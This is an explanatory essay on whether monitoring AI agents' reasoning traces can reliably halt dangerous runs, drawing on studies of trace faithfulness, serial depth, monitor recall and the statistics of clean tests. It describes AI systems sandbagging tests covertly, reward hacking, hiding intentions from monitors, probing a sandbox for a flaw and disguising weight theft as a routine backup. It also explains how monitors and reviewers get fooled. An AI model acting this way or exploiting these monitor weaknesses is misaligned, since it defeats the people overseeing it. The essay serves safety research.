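After a monitor pauses a run, someone has to decide whether the work can resume, and that person will probably read the trace. If the trace contains a false but innocent-sounding account of what the agent was doing, the reviewer may release a dangerous run that the monitor had correctly stopped.

The monitor in the earlier table flagged 18 of the 20 dangerous sessions. If reviewers release six of those 18 because the traces look harmless, only 12 of the 20 stay stopped, or 60%, although recall is still 90%. With recall *r* and a share *w* of correct flags that reviewers wrongly release, the share of dangerous sessions that stay stopped is

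*r*(1 − *w*).

The reviewers also have good reason to expect an innocent explanation, since 49 of the monitor's 67 flags were false alarms.

False statements do more damage at this stage. The monitor only has to find one alarming passage, and nothing untrue in the rest of the trace can remove it. The reviewer wants to know whether there is an innocent explanation for that passage, and the obvious place to look is the rest of the trace. Suppose that the agent repairing the backup had written this instead:

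> The backup failed because the disk is full. The biggest folder holds the model weights. I'll split it and copy the pieces to the overflow server, as we did in March.

A topic rule would stop the agent for reasoning about moving the weights, and the reviewer would then see what looks like a routine repair. Releasing the agent is the right decision if the overflow server belongs to the company. But the trace would be the same if the server were outside the company and nobody had done any such thing in March, and releasing the agent would then let the theft go ahead.

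An account like this doesn't have to be a deliberate lie. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found false justifications without planting any hints. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres to conclude that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they reversed the question, the model dropped that reasoning, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and often answered no again. Each argument looks reasonable until someone compares the two, and a reviewer normally has only one trace.

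This kind of contradiction was rare in reasoning models. It affected 0.37% of the pairs for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens slightly increased Claude's rate. Arcuschin and colleagues note that changing the wording may change which facts a model recalls, which could produce some of the contradictions without any rationalising. The experiment therefore shows how convincing a false account can be, but gives little evidence of how often a reviewer would encounter one.

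Reviewers can protect themselves by checking the account against other evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that people in critical jobs also have to explain themselves, but others can check their explanations against documents. In the backup example, the reviewer could look up who owns the server and what happened in March. A sensible policy would let the trace count as a reason to keep an agent stopped, but never as the only reason to release it. Some harmless work would then stay paused while someone looked for evidence.

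The policy is much harder to follow when only the motive is suspicious. If a monitor flags an agent for failing a test on purpose, the reviewer can't tell from the wrong answers whether they were deliberate, and has no server address to look up. The reviewer could compare the results with the agent's performance on similar tasks, but may otherwise have only the trace as evidence.

Permanently ending a run removes the need to decide whether to resume it, but someone still has to decide whether to run the job again or keep using the model. Reasoning that looks innocent can also do harm before any pause. OpenAI's rule for critical security boundaries gives the responsible teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and a convincing trace could lead them to dismiss a real one.

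### One alarm among several

Other people agree that traces are useful but don't want to rely so heavily on stopping the system. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it monitored all external use in which the model worked with tools. Yet the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to do what it should, as the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. The news site Transformer quotes another passage that calls underlying alignment "the main lever for avoiding misalignment harm" and monitoring an "additional layer of protection".

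OpenAI's other protections included running Astra on more strictly isolated systems, encrypting stored copies of the model, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and at first planned to give only a group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The isolation and access limits work the same way whether or not Astra writes down its reasoning.

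The Frontier Model Forum says that trace monitoring is "not a silver bullet" and should complement other methods, because it works best against harms that require complex reasoning and because a highly advanced model may learn to hide its intentions. A sandbox with no route to the internet can stop an agent from sending data out, whether or not the agent reasoned about it first. But sandboxes have security flaws, as OpenAI learned from the model that spent an hour finding one, and a trace monitor might detect the search.

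On this view, a monitor can be worth having even if its recall is far below what Schulz would accept. If it stops half of the dangerous episodes that other safeguards would miss, it halves the harm from them. An even weaker monitor can still help a developer discover that a model repeatedly misbehaves. If it catches 20% of episodes, and each catch is independent of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). If the model leaves out the same reason every time, however, the catches aren't independent and the monitor may catch none. Once the monitor catches an episode, the developer can retrain the model or restrict its access. On average, eight of the ten episodes will have gone through, which may be tolerable if the agent was reading files it shouldn't have but would be disastrous if it was stealing its own weights.

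Putting alignment first also has a weakness, because the alarm matters most when alignment has failed, and a misaligned model may have the most reason not to trigger it. Recall measured on ordinary mistakes could therefore greatly overstate how often the alarm would catch the failures it is meant for.

The layers also depend on each other more than they appear to. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its trace, so some of the fall in flags could be because Astra revealed less of its misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since OpenAI's monitors usually see actions as well as traces. The company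 has since added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

Critics argue that monitoring of written reasoning is already becoming less effective, and that OpenAI should trust its monitors less now rather than wait for the next model to confirm the trend. Transformer calls Astra's combination of traits "a recipe for a model that is very hard to monitor or control". It reports that OpenAI admits it would probably not catch Astra if the model tried to fail tests covertly. It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already doing so on safety work it doesn't like. Williams's worry isn't evidence that this is happening, but it shows why a developer can't rely on test results to make up for a weak monitor, since a model that fails tests on purpose makes both unreliable.

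OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings underscore the need for ways to audit alignment that go beyond the trace. That is consistent with a layered approach, in which weaker trace monitoring is a reason to strengthen other safeguards. The criticism has more force if those safeguards aren't ready to take over.

### Where the three views disagree

Both sides accept that traces are incomplete and that monitors have some use. Their most important factual disagreement is over how much harm a model can do without writing down any forbidden reasoning. Schulz's argument works only for catastrophes where a model can do almost no harm without writing such reasoning down. Those who worry about omissions expect many harmful acts to be as easy as using a hint. If they are right, a trace monitor won't stop those acts, and isolation and access limits will have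 to.

The two experiments also found different disclosure rates when a model had a reason to hide what it was doing. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned nearly all the harmful hints in its logic puzzles, yet the models that learned to exploit a reward hardly ever mentioned doing so. Designing a halting mechanism requires knowing the disclosure rate in dangerous episodes, which neither experiment measured. It also requires knowing how many undisclosed cases a monitor can catch from other signs when the dangerous step is surrounded by a lot of honest work.

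The argument from review depends on how often people release dangerous runs after reading a trace that gives an innocent account. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers flagged runs already known to be dangerous or safe, and showing the trace to only some reviewers. If the reviewers who saw the trace released more of the dangerous runs, its faithfulness would matter for the decision to resume, however good the monitor's recall.

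The case for layering protections depends on whether they fail at different times. If a model misbehaves through carelessness, the monitor or the sandbox may well catch it even though training did not prevent it. But a model that deliberately hides its reasoning may also look for weaknesses in the sandbox, in which case the failure of one layer makes the others more likely to fail.

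## Whether dangerous tasks must leave written reasoning

Schulz's claim that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its trace relies on a distinction Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025 between a trace the model uses to compute its answer and one that only rationalises an answer it already had. A model asked for the capital of France can write three sentences of reasoning that make no difference to its answer. But to follow a sum of money through 30 transfers, it must find each account before it can look up the next, and it will probably lose track unless it writes the accounts down.

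Emmons and colleagues argued that monitors had failed in earlier experiments because the models could do the tasks without a chain of thought, and that the reasoning becomes monitorable when a task requires it. Bürger and colleagues report that when Emmons and colleagues tested such tasks, monitoring was perfect or close to it.

Models also write things down out of habit. A model that writes "Let's hack" before it cheats may need to write out its plan, or it may just tend to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from need and how much from habit. The difference matters because a model could drop the habit if it learned that someone was reading its trace, but it could stop writing a trace it needs only if it became better at silent reasoning or its developer changed its design.

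### Why long serial work needs written steps

A Transformer does most of its calculations for each token in parallel, and its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do one after another without writing anything down.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of operations that a system can perform without passing through something readable, such as a token of the trace. The paper estimates it by breaking the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and finding the longest path through them. Operations that run in parallel don't lengthen the path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the network can add both pairs at once and then combine the results, and adding 4,000 numbers takes only 12.

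For a Transformer with *L* layers, *D* numbers in each internal vector and *T* tokens of text, the depth grows no faster than

*L*(log *T* + log *D*).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest, each at the maximum text length it can handle. Doubling that length would add only 20 operations to the largest model's bound. Writing adds far more operations, because each token the model writes and reads back gives it another complete pass through its layers.

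*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition and finds that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. None of the open-weight reasoning models has a depth above 17,000.

Some problems seem to need many steps in order, however much a computer can do in parallel. Under widely believed conjectures, planning a series of choices with partly random results is one of them. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a Transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length can work out whether two points in a network are connected. A Transformer of fixed depth can't do this for texts of every length.

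These results show that a sufficiently long calculation has to pass through the trace, but they don't show whether stealing a model's weights requires a calculation that long. The operations in the Gemma figures are as small as a single addition, so nobody can convert 11,662 of them into a number of planning steps. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a model can do silently, and whether the reasoning it can't do silently shows up in its trace.

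### METR's test with hard clues

METR's 2025 study is the most direct test of the second question. METR needed maths problems that a model could answer only by using a leaked clue. Multiple-choice questions were unsuitable because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a second attempt at 52 it had failed, got 16 right without any clue. So METR collected 199 hard problems with whole-number answers, and for each model kept only those that model failed in all ten attempts.

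METR then wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer, while others required work, such as an email exchange in which the model had to solve a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and add 4 to the result. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR showed the models the clues without the maths problems and told them to output a number immediately. If a model gave the right number at least 99% of the time, METR called the clue trivial. If it did so at most 1% of the time, METR classified the clue as requiring written reasoning. METR also discarded clues that a model couldn't solve reliably even with written reasoning.

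The models often struggled with the original problem instead of using the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use them.

METR examined 21,272 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B in which the model needed written reasoning to use a clue. It found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps it took to work it out, and even in those the model may have solved the maths problem without using the clue. The traces reliably showed the working, which a plan rule needs. They did not reliably include an admission that the model had used a clue, even a hard one, and an intention rule would need something closer to that admission.

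METR's detector, OpenAI's o3, caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. It still caught 99% on average when the clues were trivial. METR warns that these figures may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the honest solutions came from easier problems and the detector may have reacted to the difficulty.

METR also worked with Gray Swan, whose expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their working. One prompt told the model to write like a caveman who gets his numbers from trees and stars. The model wrote out the calculation that gave 92, then said it had stopped counting stars at 92. The prompters could get models to hide the steps for easy clues but not for hard ones, and they never produced a trace that evaded the detector, partly because the traces looked so odd. However, they used only prompts, and METR says training might teach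 a model to hide its working more effectively.

A model has to work out what a hard clue means, so the working ends up in the trace, but motives and biases can affect a trace without appearing in it. Bürger and colleagues found that a patient's sex influenced diagnoses without being mentioned. One possible explanation was that the model ignored sex while writing its trace and considered it only at the last moment. To test this, they took traces the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, cut each one off once the answer had settled, added the patient's sex to the prompt, and measured how far the answer moved. It moved only about 7% as much as it did when the model knew the patient's sex from the start.

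Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the trace, by shifting what the model wrote, yet the traces almost never mentioned it. This suggests that a monitor can't rely on a trace to reveal everything that passes through it. METR's models had to reason at length about the clue itself, whereas a bias can have small effects throughout reasoning about something else. A plan to steal weights is probably more like the clue, and a preference for failing a safety test may be more like the bias. However, the medical result comes from small models, and nobody has repeated the test with dangerous behaviour.

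### Measuring what a model can do without its trace

A test without the trace can make a model look too capable or too weak, errors that Schulz calls overshooting and undershooting. Undershooting is more dangerous because it could lead a developer to conclude that a model needs its trace when it doesn't, while overshooting only makes the developer more cautious than necessary.

The newest measurements are from September 2026, when *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported Astra's results on 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, a paper that Gould, Ward and colleagues had published in June. The results were used to estimate Astra's time horizon without written reasoning. This is the length of task that Astra completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do it. The prompt told Astra to give its final answer "as the very first token" and stop. Astra used no reasoning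 tokens, and 31 of the benchmarks required only a very short answer, so it had little room to write more than it was told to.

The resulting estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, from maths alone, is 30 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes, with a wide margin of error. *Think Fast* had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, so the margin Schulz's argument relies on is shrinking much faster than the paper predicted.

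The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests were too easy for it. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the real results put its horizon at two and a half hours with no useful upper limit. To get a more plausible answer, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Excluding the benchmarks it had mastered, without adding imaginary ones, gave about 9 minutes.

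Astra's silent ability also varies widely between tasks. It answered every question correctly in a test of chained lookups of up to ten steps, which is the same sort of work as following money between accounts. It solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen number puzzles. A single time horizon is therefore a poor guide to a particular danger, and a developer would have to test the skills that the danger requires.

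The test may also have underestimated how well Astra can reason silently. Its score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points when the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, even though these had nothing to do with the problem. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer series of steps. The testers did not train Astra to reason silently, and such training might have raised its scores further.

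How much margin is left depends on what the model has to do in that time. One commenter on the Astra post argues that four minutes is enough for a person to ask whether they want to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to explore, and that a model on a long job could do this repeatedly. Another replies that 15 to 60 minutes is too little to evade good monitors and steal a model's weights if the company is moderately competent. Both could be right, because Astra probably can't plan a whole theft silently but may be able to form the intention and choose the next small step.

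A time horizon is usually defined as the length of task a model can complete half the time, which is also too lenient a standard for a catastrophe. The curve that gives Astra a horizon of 19 minutes implies an 80% success rate at tasks of about a minute and a half and a 20% success rate at tasks of nearly four hours. The 20% figure is only an illustration because it depends strongly on the imaginary benchmarks, but a one-in-five chance of planning a catastrophe without writing anything down would be far too high for Schulz's safety case.

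### Which harms need reasoning

The argument that dangerous tasks require written reasoning applies best to long operations with many steps, such as stealing a model's weights. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks involve such operations. Ordinary security measures strengthen the argument, because every extra permission requirement or network restriction is another obstacle the model has to work out how to get past.

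The argument that dangerous tasks require written reasoning is weak for short destructive acts, such as deleting a database with one command, when the agent already has the access it needs. If the same agent first had to obtain a password and find the right server, its trace would probably show what it was doing. The amount of reasoning needed therefore depends on the agent's access as well as on the harm. Korbak and colleagues expect more dangerous acts to become easy enough to need little reasoning as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

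The argument is weakest for harms by omission. Suppose an agent reviews code written by another AI system, notices a hidden security hole and approves the code anyway. It has no plan to carry out and no obstacle to overcome. If the hole was hard to find, the trace may contain the reasoning that found it, and a monitor could notice that the agent left it out of its report. If the agent recognised the hole at a glance, the trace may not mention it. A developer could test for such omissions without relying on the trace by planting known faults and counting how many the agent reports, but this works only if the agent can't tell which faults are planted.

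OpenAI's adversarial tests of Astra point the same way. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately fail tests without being detected. This is also a kind of omission, because the model withholds an ability. On certain sabotage tasks, which required it to act, it evaded the monitors only sometimes. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a second meaning in ordinary text, and suggests that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That limit is less reassuring if a "lower reasoning" task can now be one that takes a person half an hour.

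### Reasoning in internal vectors

All of this assumes that long reasoning has to pass through words. A developer could remove that restriction by feeding the vector of numbers from the network's last layer straight back into the first, without turning it into a token. Meta's experimental Coconut works this way. Sheffield and colleagues calculate such a model's opaque depth by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of steps it takes in vectors. If the largest Gemma 3 model took 1,000 of these steps, its limit would rise from 11,662 operations to more than 11 million.

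Schulz's first claim would then fail for most long tasks, because the model could plan them without writing anything readable. The model might still produce a normal-looking trace alongside the vectors. But its reasoning would no longer have to pass through that trace, so the trace could be a rationalisation even on a hard task.

A looped Transformer is a milder change. It runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, but a developer can easily add more loops. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses this design and wrote that part of Astra's chain of thought is therefore not in natural language. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the written trace. Like making a model larger, it adds hidden computation before each token, so the model may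 need to write less.

OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Even a doubling would equal years of growth in ordinary designs. They say that greater depth may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but that the cause is unclear.

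A model can also get better at silent reasoning without becoming deeper, by learning to do several written steps in a single forward pass. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's modest depth that it needs written reasoning for a dangerous task. Developers can calculate depth before training, when the design is still easy to change, but they have to measure silent ability afterwards.

Calculating depth also requires a decision about what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes text by revising it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between the rounds, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues would count tokens as readable if the model first learned to use them from material people can understand and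 its developer hasn't turned them into a code for something else. This rule is deliberately generous, and a trace that became garbled during training would still pass. A low depth on their measure shows that long reasoning has to go through tokens, but a monitor may still be unable to understand them.

Hidden reasoning could also outlast a single session if an agent saved vectors as memories or exchanged them with other agents. A later session or another agent could then continue a plan that never appeared in text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the opaque depth of a system with such a memory as unlimited. Testing the model alone, with its trace removed and its memory empty, would then miss much of what the whole system could do.

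## How much dangerous reasoning monitors catch

Even when a model has to write down its dangerous reasoning, a monitor can still miss it. Early results were promising. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). A monitor that read the model's trace as well as its actions caught far more of the hacks than one that saw only the actions. But the study covered one kind of misbehaviour, in coding tasks, by a model that often stated what it was about to do. Researchers have since tested monitors on other kinds of misbehaviour, with more mixed results.

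### OpenAI's wider set of tests

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. In a process test, experts list the few ways of solving a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can check, such as whether the code cheats. Outcome-property tests most closely resemble what a halting mechanism does.

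Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers in almost every setting, and OpenAI judged most leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The clearest exception was Scruples, a test that looks for reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. A model can apparently act on a wish to please without writing much about it, as with the patient's sex in the medical diagnoses.

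OpenAI's headline results use the score that multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves alone. This score is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show what share of dangerous cases the monitor misses. A monitor could score 0.81 by catching 90% of dangerous cases and leaving alone 90% of harmless ones, by missing 19% of dangerous cases with no false alarms, or by catching every dangerous case and wrongly flagging 19% of harmless ones. A developer deciding whether to rely on the monitor to halt a system needs to see recall separately.

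The score also needs enough cases of each kind, since a monitor has almost nothing to catch if a hint almost never changes the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the score to follow two models through training, leaves out tests in which the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour less than 5% of the time.

### Longer reasoning, more training and stronger monitors

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests. Developers can therefore run a smaller model that reasons more instead of a large one that reasons little, and get similar ability with a more revealing chain of thought. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". The evidence comes from a family of models that OpenAI trained specially, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training as the smallest. OpenAI trained each model only once, and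 one was well off the trend, so the amount of extra computation needed is uncertain.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then hardly changed. The company warned that much larger runs might turn out differently, and newer models do look worse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although it still considers the traces legible and informative. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since Astra's design may also let it do more reasoning without writing it out. But a developer can't assume that a monitor's recall on last year's model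 will be the same on a new one.

How much dangerous reasoning is caught also depends on the monitor. When OpenAI tested several monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, the more capable ones generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer. With another model, o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor helped more if the monitor could see the reasoning trace than if it saw only actions. A developer can therefore raise recall somewhat by giving the monitor more computing power. But a monitor that reasons for longer also flags problems later, and an agent that waits for it works more slowly.

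OpenAI improved its monitoring of some models by asking them follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and giving the monitor the trace that the model wrote while answering. The improvement was larger when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time, and asking repeatedly increased it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answers, so the models evidently revealed more in their traces than in their answers. Such questions come too late to prevent a quick destructive act, but they could help a reviewer decide whether to resume a paused run.

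### Predicting an unsafe answer before the reasoning ends

A monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns which patterns of activation go with a certain behaviour. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared probes with monitors that read the words.

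They gave harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, to small open-weight reasoning models. Further training on maths and science had made these models less likely to refuse. Each monitor received the request and the trace, or the activations behind the trace, and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. The table shows results for one model, s1.1-7B, on three collections of harmful requests. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100.

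| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Best trained text classifier | 52 | 52 | 65 |
| Probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

After training on 100 examples, the probe also beat the full GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students on a set of 60 traces. The students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they focused on irrelevant features, such as the length of the trace.

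Because up to 75% of the answers were unsafe, Chan and colleagues calculated F1 for the rarer safe ones, so these figures don't give recall on unsafe answers. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are unsafe. One monitor passes 20 of the 25 safe answers and 10 unsafe ones. Another passes 16 safe answers and 3 unsafe ones. Both have an F1 of about 73, but the first misses more than three times as many unsafe answers. The study is good evidence that activations contain information the text monitors failed to extract, but it doesn't show how much harm either kind of monitor would let through.

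The text monitors struggled partly because the traces didn't reliably show whether a model would comply. In one example the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gave the instructions anyway. Other models worked through harmful material in the trace and then refused. A rule that flags harmful topics would have caught both, though the second would have been a false alarm. A rule that flags harmful intentions could easily have missed the first.

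The probe did not always have an advantage. On a measure that averages over all thresholds, a text classifier roughly matched it for one of two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and beat it for the other.

Chan and colleagues' results on timing may be more useful for a halting mechanism. They cut traces off after each sentence and had the model answer from there, to see how early the outcome became predictable. Their probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the model had written anything to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace, and the probe needed about half the trace to be reliable. It could predict the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 after five sentences or fewer. An operator who wants to stop the model early therefore has to accept more mistakes.

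*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) found a similar advantage on a different task. It used probes to detect when a model uses a hint and then justifies the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A probe applied before the model wrote its first word did about as well as GPT-5-nano reading the whole trace, and one applied at the end did better.

Probes, however, need labelled examples of the behaviour. Researchers can easily collect thousands of refused and answered requests, but nobody has a collection of real attempts by a model to steal its own weights. A probe for that would have to learn from staged attempts, and might detect the staging rather than the theft. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

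### When reading the trace makes a monitor worse

Reading the trace can also make a monitor less accurate. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found cases where a monitor correctly flagged an answer when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after also reading the model's reasoning.

Researchers trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. One learned to comply with harmful requests, and the others learned to favour risky choices, safe choices, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. The researchers then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite behaviour, and told it to reason through them. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and wrote increasingly strained arguments that they were following them. One model argued that a racist essay would be good for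 society because it would anger people and so lead to action against racism.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion fixed in advance. To test how it affected monitoring, they had the original Llama 3 8B judge whether each answer kept to the spirit of the constitution, once with the trace and once without. They counted the answers that it correctly flagged without the trace but approved with it. The count rose over training in all five settings. With a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the trend disappeared, and the trace misled the monitor in at most 2 of about 60 cases at any stage of training.

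A stronger monitor would therefore have solved most of the problem in this experiment. But Howe and Carroll point out that companies commonly use monitors much smaller than the models they watch, because large ones are slow and expensive. Having the small monitor pass uncertain cases to a larger one may not help, since it won't flag a case as uncertain when the reasoning has misled it. It is also unclear whether the best monitors could detect misleading reasoning from the best models, because the Gemini monitor was much more capable than the model it judged.

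The experiment may exaggerate the effect. In the main version, the prompt told the models to state what they thought was the right response before working through the principles, which encourages them to justify that response. In a version without that step, the models obeyed the principles more often and the trend was less smooth. The training data also rewarded only the unwanted behaviour, and Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model that way. None of the tasks required the models to write out their reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about plans that a model has to write down.

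When a model argues itself into a harmful action, its chain of thought can record that reasoning accurately and still mislead the monitor, so making the record more faithful wouldn't prevent this kind of miss. A monitor that searches for a forbidden plan can flag the plan and ignore the excuses around it, but one that decides whether the behaviour is acceptable overall has to weigh the excuses, and may accept them.

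As a simple precaution, a developer can run the monitor twice, once with the trace and once with only the actions, and stop the system if either run flags it. This would have caught every case that Howe and Carroll counted, because the monitor had flagged all of them without the trace. Besides requiring a second run, this precaution would stop the system for false alarms from either run.

### Attacks that a monitor misses every time

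According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only 8 of them every time.

Of the 40 attacks, each tried ten times, the monitor missed 20 every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times. Its recall over all 400 trials was therefore between 23% and 47%. Even if every attack had only a 23% chance of being caught in each trial, the chance of missing one ten times in a row would be 0.77<sup>10</sup>, or about 7%, so roughly 3 of the 40 attacks should have escaped every time. Since 20 did, something about those attacks must have made the monitor miss them repeatedly.

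Repeated checks help much less when a monitor tends to miss the same attacks each time. If each trial had a 23% chance of catching any given attack, ten trials would have caught about 93% of the attacks at least once, but Anthropic's ten trials caught only 50%.

Running the same monitor again mainly removes misses that happened by chance. To catch the rest, a developer needs a monitor that fails for different reasons, perhaps one built on another model, one that doesn't see the trace, or a probe. Even these may miss the same attacks. For example, two language models trained on similar text could easily both miss an attack if its trace and commands look like routine maintenance.

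### How little a clean test proves

Suppose that a monitor catches every one of *n* independent dangerous cases. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true miss rate were above this limit, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a miss. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of dangerous cases, a developer must test it on about 300 of them and find no misses. Showing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If the monitor misses one case, the 1% limit requires about 475 cases instead of 300.

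Published tests are often much smaller than this. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a monitor that checks what the company's coding agents do on employees' computers, mainly their edits and commands. This isn't a test of trace reading, but the limit on the miss rate is calculated the same way. The last column gives the 95% upper limit, calculated here from the counts.

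| Test cases | Number | Caught | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 13% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 8% |
| Attacks from scholars working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 10% |
| Real sessions edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% | 45% |

The five edited sessions are the most realistic, but they provide the weakest evidence because there are so few of them. A monitor that missed almost half of such attacks would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all five.

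All of these limits assume independent cases, and test cases often aren't. Researchers commonly take a few scenarios and produce many versions of each. If the versions in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together with correlation *ρ*, then *n* cases in groups of *g* are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 cases made from 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 55, and the limit on the miss rate after a clean test is about 5.5% instead of 1%. If every version of a scenario gives the same result, the 300 cases are worth just 30. A test without misses gives no way to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The developer has to argue from the design of the test that the cases really differ.

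A test also measures only the parts of the system it includes. Anthropic passes its monitor's flags through a second model, which removes common kinds of false alarm before a researcher sees the rest. The recall figures are for the monitor without this filter. If the filter wrongly removed one in ten correct flags, recall would fall from 91% to about 82%.

### Why test cases differ from real ones

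Anthropic's monitor did well on the cases in the table, but the company's monitoring missed half of the 40 attacks that Axios describes as "specially designed". Axios does not say how they were designed, but recall evidently depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and how hard they tried. Even the five edited sessions could have been harder to catch, because their editors did not test versions against a monitor and keep the ones that got through, as a capable model with reason to avoid detection might.

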